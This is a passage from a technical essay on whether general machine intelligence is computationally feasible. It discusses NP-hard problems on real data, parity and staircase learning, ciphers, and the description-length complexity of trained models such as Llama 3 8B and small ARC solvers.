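Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence, so a single machine that had it would refute them. They propose testing machines on constantly renewed data that developers can't train on or optimise for. They predict that machines will fail because they can't cope with sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, that prediction is already false, because almost any paragraph-long question is a new sequence and language models answer many such questions correctly. Landgrebe and Smith may mean data from a source that has changed since training. If a machine kept up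 with people on such data for years, that would be strong evidence against them. People go on learning as the world changes, so a fair test would let the machine keep learning too.

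## Whether problems that are hard in theory are hard on real data

Kosoy's conjecture and the Ingenia theorem both rely on problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. But a learner only has to handle the cases it encounters, which may be far easier than the worst ones. Planning a delivery route, checking a microchip and predicting a protein's shape are all NP-hard in their general form, yet computers handle real examples of each. Other problems still seem to be beyond every efficient learner, including some that can be stated in a sentence.

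### Real and contrived round trips

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. How hard it is to get close to the shortest trip depends on which distances we allow. If they can be any numbers, it is NP-hard to guarantee a trip within a fixed multiple of the shortest, or even within a multiple that grows as a power of the number of places, according to *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020).

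To see why, suppose there are 20 towns, some of which have direct roads between them. Finding out whether a round trip can visit each town once using only those roads is an NP-hard kind of problem. Suppose also that the distance between two towns is 1 if a road joins them and a million if not. The shortest tour then has a length of 20 if the trip exists, and more than a million if it doesn't. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would return a tour of at most 20,000 in the first case, so the length of its tour would show whether the trip exists.

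Real distances don't behave like this, because the shortest route between two towns is never longer than a route through a third. This condition is called the triangle inequality. Given only this condition, a fast method from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and the 2020 paper improved that guarantee very slightly. For points on a flat map, fast methods can get as close to the shortest tour as we like, as Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026) explain in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*.

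Liu and colleagues study the case where the direct distance between two stops is at most β times the detour through a third, with β between ½ and 1. This is the ordinary triangle inequality when β = 1. When β = ½, all distances must be equal, so all tours have the same length. Values in between arise naturally, for example when a driver spends some time at each stop. At β = 0.6 their method guarantees a tour at most 10 per cent longer than the shortest, whereas the previous best guarantee was about 17 per cent. The guarantee improves steadily as β decreases.

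In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved that when distances obey the triangle inequality, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 111/110, or about 0.9 per cent, of the shortest. The true limit on such guarantees lies somewhere between 0.9 per cent and almost 50 per cent, but nobody knows where.

Routing problems on real maps are much easier to solve than these figures suggest. In 2025 researchers found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which would take 178 days. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. It also quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which assumes the laptop would check the routes one by one.

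An hour after he received the table of walking times, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a tour only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he merged 47 such tours the next day and got one that later proved to be the shortest. His program is a heuristic, so it couldn't prove this. The proof took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

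The proof starts with an easier problem, in which a tour may use a fraction of a link between two stops. The fractions at each stop must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. This rule alone doesn't guarantee a single tour. If six stops form two distant groups of three, a separate triangle through each group satisfies it. A second rule therefore requires the fractions on the links between any group of stops and the rest to add up to at least two. Every real tour satisfies both rules, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour.

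A program called Concorde adds more rules of this kind to raise the lower limit towards the length of the best tour found. When progress stalls, it divides the remaining tours into those that use a certain link and those that don't, and treats each group as a separate subproblem. The Korean tour needed only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for a 2021 tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments. The computation takes too long to repeat on many examples, so the researchers ask whether they were just lucky this time.

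The largest travelling salesman problem anyone has solved exactly has 85,900 points and comes from chip design, according to University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The record in 1954 was 49 cities. Researchers who accept a small error can handle much larger problems. University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) reports a tour that is provably at most 0.00074 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

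People can construct small cases that are very hard to solve. *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) describes sets of 52 points that take Concorde, a program for solving the traveling salesman problem, more than two days. Concorde solves one smaller example, with the points arranged along three lines, in under a second, but it needs more than 1,000 seconds after a slight change in how many points lie on each line.

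In *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018), the solver Concorde took 129 seconds on the slowest standard test problem with up to 1,000 points. The paper estimates that a specially constructed set of 1,000 points would take more than 10^27 times as long. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from sets of at most 200 points, but even if it were a billion times too high, the problem would still take far too long to solve.

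Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, identify one cause of such behaviour. They construct cases, some of them on a flat map, where Concorde's method needs a number of rules about groups of stops that grows exponentially with the number of stops. With any smaller set of rules, the method returns disconnected loops that are shorter than any tour. Concorde's running time also grows exponentially on these cases, even though the fractional answer is very close to the length of the shortest tour. The difficulty is therefore in closing that small gap, which matters for proving that a route is the shortest but hardly at all for finding a good one. Human abilities are mostly closer to finding a good route.

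### Industrial and random satisfiability problems

Satisfiability shows the same contrast between problems from practice and problems without structure. Given a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", a program must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds, or show that this is impossible. An engineer can describe a microchip as such a list and add the condition that its output is wrong. If no values satisfy the whole list, the chip can't make that error.

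Modern programs called SAT solvers routinely solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, and some with millions. But a few hundred variables can be too many if the conditions are random, with three variables in each and about 4.3 conditions per variable. Random problems of this kind are hardest near that ratio. With far fewer conditions there are usually many solutions, so one is easy to find, and with far more, contradictions appear quickly.

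A SAT solver assigns some values, works out what they imply, and continues until two conditions conflict. It then traces which choices caused the conflict and adds a new condition that forbids that combination. If three choices caused the conflict, the new condition rules out an eighth of all possible assignments, but if 50 did, it rules out only one in 2^50. The parts of a microchip mostly interact with a few other parts, so a conflict often has few causes, while conflicts in random problems tend to have many. This is a plausible explanation of why solvers do better on microchip problems than on random ones, but it is incomplete. Researchers have proposed several measures of structure, and none reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

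Despite such successes, Dean and Naibo (2024) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open mathematical questions. They treat the discovery of proofs as the general problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the accepted axioms, which no program can solve in every case.

One of Dean and Naibo's test cases is a question that a SAT solver settled in 2016, which asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, share a colour. No such colouring exists, because it is already impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Dean and Naibo class the solver's method as a refinement of brute force. But the number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits, so the solver must have excluded nearly all of them without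 trying them. Calling the method brute force hides the exclusion that made it work, and Dean and Naibo themselves say that philosophers have yet to clarify what the term means.

Dean and Naibo also raise the best objection to their own argument, that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier than arbitrary ones. Their example is a quick test for primes of the form 2^p − 1. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the result, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. For 31, which is 2^5 − 1, this gives 4, 14, 8, 0, and reaching zero after p − 2 = 3 steps proves that 31 is prime. The test works only because these numbers have a special form. Dean and Naibo take the objection seriously but don't resolve it. Their forecast about AI rests on three examples, the latest from 2024, so newer results could overturn it.

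### Protein folding

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids seems to require an impractically large search. If each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes.

In 1998 computer scientists proved that a simplified version of the protein-folding problem is NP-hard. Their model treats a protein as a string of beads on a square or cubic grid, where some beads avoid water and the others don't. The best fold is the one with the most pairs of water-avoiding beads next to each other. A real protein can move in far more ways, so one might have expected the real problem to be harder.

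DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted most structures accurately in 2020 at CASP14, a contest that uses structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Biologists now use such predictions routinely, and DeepMind has released more than 200 million of them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Proteins that have few known relatives or that change shape remain harder to predict.

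AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and it compares each new sequence with related ones from other species instead of searching through the possible folds. If a mutation enlarges one of two amino acids that touch in the folded protein, a second mutation that shrinks the other may restore the fit, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. When two positions often change together, that is a clue that they are close in space. The grid model contains no such clue, because the proof covers every possible sequence, including those with no relatives.

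Natural proteins are also a selected subset of all possible chains. A cell has no way to solve NP-hard problems in general, so a chain whose best fold was very hard to find would usually get stuck in some other shape. If its function depended on the best fold, natural selection would tend to eliminate it. The proteins that survive mostly fold reliably, often within seconds. The hardness proof is still correct, but it applies to a much larger set of chains than the one biologists care about.

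### Parity, where learning becomes search

Natural problems may be easy because they contain many partial clues, which the parity problem lacks. In the sparse version, each input has n bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden set of k are 1. For n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets when k is 3 and about 10 billion when k is 10.

The difficulty is in finding the right set of bits among the candidates, not in getting enough data. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after 20 examples there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any wrong set of three bits still fits. For sets of ten bits, 40 examples reduce that chance to about 1 per cent.

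In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on this problem. The networks succeeded on small cases, but training time grew roughly as n^k. At that rate, doubling the number of bits makes training take about eight times as long when k is 3 and about a thousand times as long when k is 10. The networks also did no better than guessing for a long period before abruptly succeeding.

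Barak and colleagues found that the networks made steady progress that their error rates didn't show, so this isn't quite the blind search it looks like. A network's first, random calculations can be very slightly related to the answer. For example, the parity of three bits and a majority vote of the same bits agree on only two of the eight possible inputs, 000 and 111, so knowing the vote helps predict the parity.

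The clue fades quickly as the problem grows. With 51 bits, three of which count toward the parity, a majority vote of all 51 agrees with the parity about 49.9 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 190,000 examples. If nine bits count, it takes about 140 billion. Gradient descent can amplify a faint clue, but only if there are enough examples to detect it.

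Solving the examples as equations fails if someone flips one label in ten at random. With 50 bits, the chance that 50 examples all have correct labels is about half a per cent, so one could keep drawing sets of 50 until the equations worked. With 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about one in 10^46, which is too small for this to work. Nobody knows a fast general method for parity with noisy labels, and cryptographers have designed codes whose security depends on its difficulty.

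### Staircases

Small changes to the target can make the problem easy. Abbe and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions in which each part prepares the learner for the next. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, a parity is just a product, and a short staircase looks like this:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The last term is the parity of three bits, which would be hard to find among many irrelevant ones if f had no other terms. But the first term makes f higher on average when x₁ is +1, so the learner can find x₁ without knowing the other two bits. It can then find x₂ by checking which single bit, multiplied by x₁, helps to predict f, and x₃ in the same way. For a staircase of ten bits among 50, a learner that goes one step at a time has to consider at most 50 + 49 + ... + 41 = 455 possibilities, compared with about 10 billion sets of ten bits if f were only their parity.

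The size of the largest step matters more than the number of steps. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, a learner that has found x₁ must still find three more bits together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) call the number of new bits in the largest step the leap, and argue that a neural network's training time grows roughly as n raised to the power of the leap, when the leap is at least two. So a function of only ten bits can be infeasible to learn even though some functions of many more bits are easy.

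Newer theory applies the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) break a long parity into pairs, so that eight bits give four answers, then two, then one. They prove that a simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the procedure in a single update if its training includes the correct intermediate answers. Without those answers, training by gradients needs a very large number of steps.

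Abbe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They measure roughly how many parts of the input a learner must look at together to learn anything about the answer, and argue that transformers can't efficiently learn tasks where this number is large. Writing down intermediate steps can make the same tasks learnable, but only if the steps break up the problem.

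These results are about idealised networks and tasks, so they don't measure how hard each step is to learn from real text. They do give a reason to check whether the data includes intermediate steps. Textbooks contain worked sums, and programmers leave comments that explain their code, so the training data breaks many hard procedures into smaller parts. Where people have written down only the answers, or have not yet found a useful first step, the problem may be much more like parity.

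### The cipher example

Kosoy's critic in *Computation complexity of AGI design* offered the stream cipher as a pattern that no learner will find. A cipher's pattern is better hidden than parity's because experts design the cipher to leave no clue that a fast program could detect. The simplest generators do leave clues. Suppose each new bit is the parity of certain bits among the previous 64. The sequence looks random to the eye and can run for about 2^64 bits before it repeats, but 128 consecutive bits give enough equations to work out the rule and predict the rest.

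Strong ciphers include steps that make those equations unusable. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. The program is still short, and anyone who has the key can run it almost instantly. Cryptographers know of no way for a learner to benefit from more data produced with the same key. They are confident because decades of attacks have failed. They have no proof, since a proof would also settle whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be solved quickly.

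The cipher shows that a short rule doesn't always make data learnable, but a program doesn't need to predict it to match people, who can't predict it either. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that trying every candidate is the best method only when testing a bad candidate doesn't help locate the good ones. The commenter said such problems are so rare that people collect them for use in cryptography, and that even most of those allow some shortcut. The commenter didn't count how often people meet such problems, but the effort that goes into designing good ciphers is some evidence that this kind of unpredictability doesn't often arise by accident.

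### Why natural data might be easier

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) look for the reason in physics. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, they point out that there are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades. A table giving the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only millions of weights can tell cats from dogs, so the function they compute must be very unusual.

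The explanation starts from the simple mathematical form of the basic laws of physics. Their energy formulas are polynomials in which no term multiplies more than a few variables together. Things also directly affect only what is near them (locality), and the same laws hold everywhere (symmetry).

Locality and symmetry reduce how many numbers a model needs. Suppose the probability of a square picture with a million pixels depends only on how pairs of pixels match. There are about 500 billion pairs, and each could need its own number. If only neighbouring pixels affect one another, only about two million pairs matter. If the same rule also applies across the whole picture, two numbers are enough, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones. Convolutional networks build in both properties.

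Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick add that natural data often arise in stages. For example, a few physical quantities determine the objects in a scene, the objects and the light determine an image, and the camera adds noise. A network with many layers can undo such a process one stage at a time. They prove that some calculations a small deep network can do would require an extremely large network if it had only one hidden layer.

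Critics have disputed different parts of this account. The physicists David Schwab and Pankaj Mehta replied in 2016, mainly to defend their own earlier comparison between deep networks and a technique physicists use to describe systems at coarser scales. The main argument, about functions that small networks can approximate, could still hold even if Schwab and Mehta were right.

A more damaging objection is that a small network may exist but training may be unable to find it. Parity is a clear example. It is a product of bits, which a deep network can multiply in pairs using only a few neurons per multiplication. Parity therefore needs only a small network by the standard of Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, yet gradient descent fails to learn it. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied patterns that have both coarse and fine detail. They proved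 that training a deep network is likely to fail when nearly all the information is in the fine detail. They also conjectured that deep learning works in general only where a shallower network could already make some progress, which is close to saying that the data must have a staircase structure.

Physics also can't fully explain why real data are easy to learn, because a computer running a cipher obeys the same simple, local and symmetric laws as a cat, yet its output is hard to learn. Whether data are easy depends on the process that produced them under those laws. The argument from physics is weaker for text than for photographs, since nobody has derived the statistics of conversation from physics. The best evidence that text is easy to learn is still that models have learned so much from it.

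Human skills also differ from parity and ciphers in that people acquire them. A child learns to talk from a limited amount of speech, with a brain that would fail at a 50-bit parity problem, so some feasible process must be able to learn speech from the data that children get. But children don't start from nothing, and Kosoy could reply that their inborn bias makes the data easy and that evolution needed luck to find this bias.

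## How large the programs produced by training are

Training may produce a very large program even when the data are easy to learn from, and the number of weights is a poor guide to how large the program needs to be. The experiment on Boolean functions in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) used networks with ten layers, each 40 artificial neurons wide. Such a network has more than 13,000 weights, or over 200,000 bits at 16 bits each. But 128 bits are enough to write out any function of its seven binary inputs in full, so the network takes up more than 1,500 times as many bits as the function needs.

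Nobody can write out a language model's function in the same way, because the model accepts too many possible texts. We can only look for shorter programs that do the same job. Each one puts an upper limit on that job's program complexity.

### Three upper limits for one model

Llama 3 8B is a language model whose weights Meta released publicly in 2024. It has 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025).

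Compressing the weights gives the most direct upper limit. Engineers can round each weight from 32 bits to 4, which shrinks the file to 4 gigabytes, or 32 billion bits. That is 32 times Turing's guess for a program that could hold a conversation. The rounded model isn't quite the same program, but *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods reduce performance only slightly.

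A program could instead contain the training code and the data, and repeat the training to produce the weights. Morris and colleagues put the data at about 7 terabytes, or 56 trillion bits. That is less than 4 bits per token, so they must have assumed strong compression. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so storing the data uncompressed would take 17 bits per token, or 32 terabytes in total.

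Levin complexity also includes the logarithm of the training time. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. Training Llama 3 8B therefore took about 7 × 10^23 operations, which adds 79 bits. Even the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 would add only 89 bits.

If we take the data as given, only the training code counts toward the program's size. Karpathy's microgpt implements the bare method in about 64,000 bits. Suppose the code for a real training run takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, including whatever makes the run exactly repeatable.

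| What the program contains | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The weights, rounded to 4 bits each | 32 billion |
| The training code, the data and 79 bits for running time | 56 trillion or more |
| The training code and 79 bits for running time, with the data supplied | 8 million (assumed) |

The program is 1,750 times longer than the rounded weights if the data is counted, and 4,000 times shorter than them if it isn't. Anyone who claims that a capable program has high Levin complexity therefore has to say whether the data counts toward the program's length.

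Kosoy's conjecture depends on whether a much shorter program could do the same job as a trained model. If no program much shorter than the rounded weights can do what Llama 3 8B does, a blind search without the training text would need about 2^(32 billion) steps. Meta, which had the text, found the weights in fewer than 2^80. Kosoy could answer that human minds wrote the text, so evolution had already done much of the searching.

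Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, used no human games, and that the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. Yet the resulting weights take up megabytes and produce superhuman play. Since there are no human data to count, the Levin complexity of those weights is at most the length of some fairly short code plus fewer than 90 bits for running time, so a superhuman chess player is simple by this measure. But chess is a narrow task, and its rules let a learner simulate the game perfectly for practice.

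### Describing a network without its weights

Researchers have looked for shorter descriptions of trained networks since long before language models. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels for 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Bob already has the pictures. With ten possible labels, each one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the plain list takes 199,000 bits. Alice could instead send a trained network for Bob to label the pictures with, but its weights alone would take more than 8.6 million bits. Even shrunk by the usual methods, the weights would take more than 400,000 bits, twice as many as the plain list.

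With prequential coding, Alice can send Bob the labels without sending any weights. They start with identical untrained networks, and Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train their networks on those labels and use the predictions to encode and decode the next batch, so labels that the network predicts well take few bits. After each batch, they retrain on all the labels sent so far. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice.

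Blier and Ollivier reduced the total to 4,100 bits with a network that classified 99.5 per cent of new digits correctly. For 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they reduced the total from 166,000 bits to 45,300. Sending a network of similar accuracy as plain weights would have taken more than 428 million bits.

The 4,100 bits are an upper limit on what the network had to learn from the labels. They aren't a complete digit recogniser, because Bob also needs the pictures and the training code. A network that only memorised the labels would not reduce the number of bits. Large networks can memorise random labels and score 100 per cent on the training pictures, but no code can send random labels in appreciably fewer bits than the plain list.

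The size of the weights is more conspicuous in language models. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used several of these models to compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The common program gzip reduces that file to 32.3 per cent of its size, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, reduces it to 8.9 per cent. But the weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and adding them brings the total to 1,408.9 per cent of the original size. A network of only 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the file, reaches 17.0 per cent without its weights and 17.7 per cent with them.

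The small network therefore gives the shorter total description of a gigabyte. Llama 2 saves an extra 81 megabytes on each gigabyte, so if both networks kept compressing at these rates, its savings would offset the size of its weights after about 170 gigabytes.

Delétang and colleagues also compressed a network's weights with gzip, which reduced them to 92 per cent of their original size. This doesn't prove that weights are nearly incompressible, because programs like gzip search mainly for repeated strings, and trained weights contain few of those even when a much shorter program could produce them.

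Qiu and colleagues found a way to leave out the exact training text as well. They train a teacher network on real text and a student network only on text that the student generates itself. At each step, the student generates numbered candidates, and the teacher selects one for it to learn from. Anyone with the same untrained student and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only has to record the number of each one selected. If the student already writes much as the teacher does, one of the first candidates will be good enough, and its number will be short. If only one candidate in a thousand is good enough, the number takes about ten bits. The length of the code therefore reflects how much the teacher had to correct the student during training.

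Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The code used between ten and a hundred times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, it used about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models.

They also compared networks of different sizes at the point where each predicted text equally well. The larger the network, the fewer bits its shortest known description took, even though the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. This is because a larger network learns more from each example and so needs fewer corrections from the teacher.

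At 1 bit per weight, Llama 3 8B would shrink to 8 billion bits. But Meta trained it on almost 1,900 tokens per weight, and this kind of code gets longer throughout training, so the figure may not apply. The code also describes the student, which follows the teacher closely but isn't a copy of it. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths without producing the files, because finding suitable candidates can take impractically long.

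### How much a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much small language models can memorise by training them on random sequences of tokens. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits the model saves in encoding the data is therefore the number it has memorised. As the dataset grows, this number rises and then levels off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models that stored each weight in 16 bits memorised 3.51 bits per weight on average, and those that used 32 bits memorised 3.83, so the 16 extra bits added only 0.32 bits of capacity per weight.

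We can give a lower limit as well as an upper one for the complexity of networks filled with random data, because random data almost certainly have no description much shorter than the data themselves. If a network lets us save a million bits in describing the data, the network's own shortest description can't be much under a million bits. Otherwise, we could combine it with the shortened description of the data and get a total much shorter than the data. These networks are therefore about as complex as their capacity allows.

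Text isn't random, so we can't conclude the same about language models. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B could hold at most 29 billion bits, close to the 32 billion in its rounded weights. That is about 1/2,000 of the size of its compressed training data, so it must have discarded most of the text or replaced it with patterns that apply to many passages. Morris and colleagues saw this happen in models trained on real text. The models memorised particular passages until the data exceeded their capacity, then memorised less of each passage and learned more that was true of text in general.

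The figure of 3.6 bits doesn't hold for all networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels, in which small networks held only about 0.78 bits per weight. Capacity evidently depends on the network's design, the task and the training, so converting a number of weights into a number of bits requires checking all three.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

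Capacity tells us how much a network could hold. To measure how much structure there is in the data for it to learn, Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity they call epiplexity. It is based on description length, with a limit T on running time. Among all programs P that finish within T, take the one that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to state the data with P's help.

The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program. The second term, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

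Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, since a tiny program that assigns equal probabilities predicts them as well as any other program. A strong cipher's output also has almost none for an observer who lacks the key and has limited time, though its Kolmogorov and Levin complexity are both low.

Finzi and colleagues show that a network can learn a lot of structure from data generated by a short rule. They trained networks on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify one. The networks saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15 they soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and they acquired far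 more structure than with either other rule.

The structure consists of shortcuts. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network that lacks the computing power to work through all the steps can still learn how the shapes behave. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them and the length of the best program dropped sharply, probably because the step-by-step networks had learned the short rule itself and were applying it over and over.

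The length of the shortest program for a job therefore depends on how long the program may run. A human-level program has to answer at roughly human speed. Some very short program might reproduce human conversation by simulating the world from the laws of physics, but it would be far too slow.

Some kinds of natural data contain more learnable structure than others. When Finzi and colleagues gave networks the same computing budget for each kind, the networks learned the most structure from web text, less from records of chess games and the least from small photographs. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Even in the text, structure made up only a tiny part of the information.

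These are estimates, made with the best coding method available, of how much neural networks of up to 160 million weights learn. A shorter program of some other kind might do as well, and the theory does little to rule that out. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of cryptography, that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits of data, that logarithm is about 40. They acknowledge that this is very little structure compared with what they measure in natural data.

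### Why large models don't set a minimum

No proof is likely to close this gap. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that complexity above a certain limit can't be proved, and Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if the weights of Llama 3 8B have no description shorter than a billion bits, nobody will be able to prove it. The only available evidence for a large minimum is that attempts to find something smaller have failed.

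That failure would be stronger evidence if engineers chose the size of a network to fit the finished program. But they have good reason to choose a larger one, because larger networks learn more from the same data. A network may need billions of weights to find a solution that far fewer could carry out.

The models are also trained to do more than match one person. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a detective story is about to name the murderer. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then added the clues, but a model that predicts the name has to work it out from the clues. Predicting what people write can therefore require abilities they didn't use to write it.

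However, a model's size sets an upper limit on program length only for the jobs the model can do. If Llama 3 8B can't learn a new trade in a month as a person can, its 32 billion bits set no upper limit on the length of a program that could.

### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

Very small networks have solved some problems that many people expected to need large ones. Two of them tackle ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. A network with only two layers updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and then starts again from the improved draft. Every step uses the same weights, so a short program can carry out a long calculation.

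The model solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and about 8 per cent of those in the harder second version. These scores are well below those of the largest models now, but they were higher than those of many earlier models with thousands of times as many weights. Its weights take up 14 megabytes at 16 bits each.

However, besides its 7 million weights, the model learns a list of numbers for each puzzle, which it uses as a label. It trains on the worked examples from the test puzzles, in many recoloured and rotated versions, but not on the puzzles' answers. When Roye-Azar and colleagues (2025) replaced the right label with a blank or random one, the model solved no puzzles. It therefore can't solve a new puzzle without more training. The program that solves unfamiliar puzzles is the learner together with its training run, and the 7 million weights are a product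 of that program.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), has about 76,000 weights and starts every puzzle untrained. It treats the puzzle as a file to compress. The network turns a compact code into the puzzle's grids, and gradient descent adjusts both the code and the weights to minimize the total number of bits in the code and the corrections to the output. The file doesn't include the answer grid, so the network's output for that grid is left uncorrected and becomes its answer. The idea is that the shortest description of the examples will usually contain the puzzle's rule, and that the rule will also produce the correct answer.

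CompressARC solved about 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, taking roughly 20 minutes for each on a single graphics card. It computes its weights from scratch for each puzzle, so only the code counts towards the length of the program. It also has no training set that could account for the result. CompressARC is therefore the clearest case of a short program that solves some abstract puzzles from a few examples.

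Liao and Gu did put knowledge into the code. They designed the network to start out treating all colours alike, with no preference between a grid and its mirror image. Chollet would call these assumptions priors. They take up little space, but they suit this family of puzzles, and CompressARC can't do anything except solve them. Its success shows that this kind of reasoning doesn't always need a large store of experience. A human-level program would have to reason about much more than grids, and we don't know how much longer that would make it.

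### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy believes that most of a large model's weights store knowledge it could do without. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion weights that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge to reason and use tools as well as possible. It would look facts up when it needed them. He later guessed that a billion weights might be enough for a very good one. At 4 bits each, a billion weights take up half a gigabyte.

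Storing facts does seem to take many weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, cites measurements of between 2 and 4 bits of stored knowledge per weight. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. No person knows more than a small fraction of those facts. If someone knew ten million facts of 50 bits each, 250 million weights could hold them at 2 bits per weight.

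There is also some evidence that large models learn more than the facts in their training data. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recorded speech. Not counting the size of the weights, Chinchilla reduced the photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. Facts about history or chemistry can't have helped with this, so the model must have used some more general skill at picking up a pattern from what came just before.

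But this doesn't tell us how many of the 70 billion weights the skill needs, or whether it would still work without the rest. Knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate. For example, a doctor has to know enough to suspect a rare disease before looking it up. If the core relies on a library, we also have to decide whether the library counts as part of the program. A person may use a library too, so a fair comparison can leave out the facts in it that the person would also have to look up, but no others.

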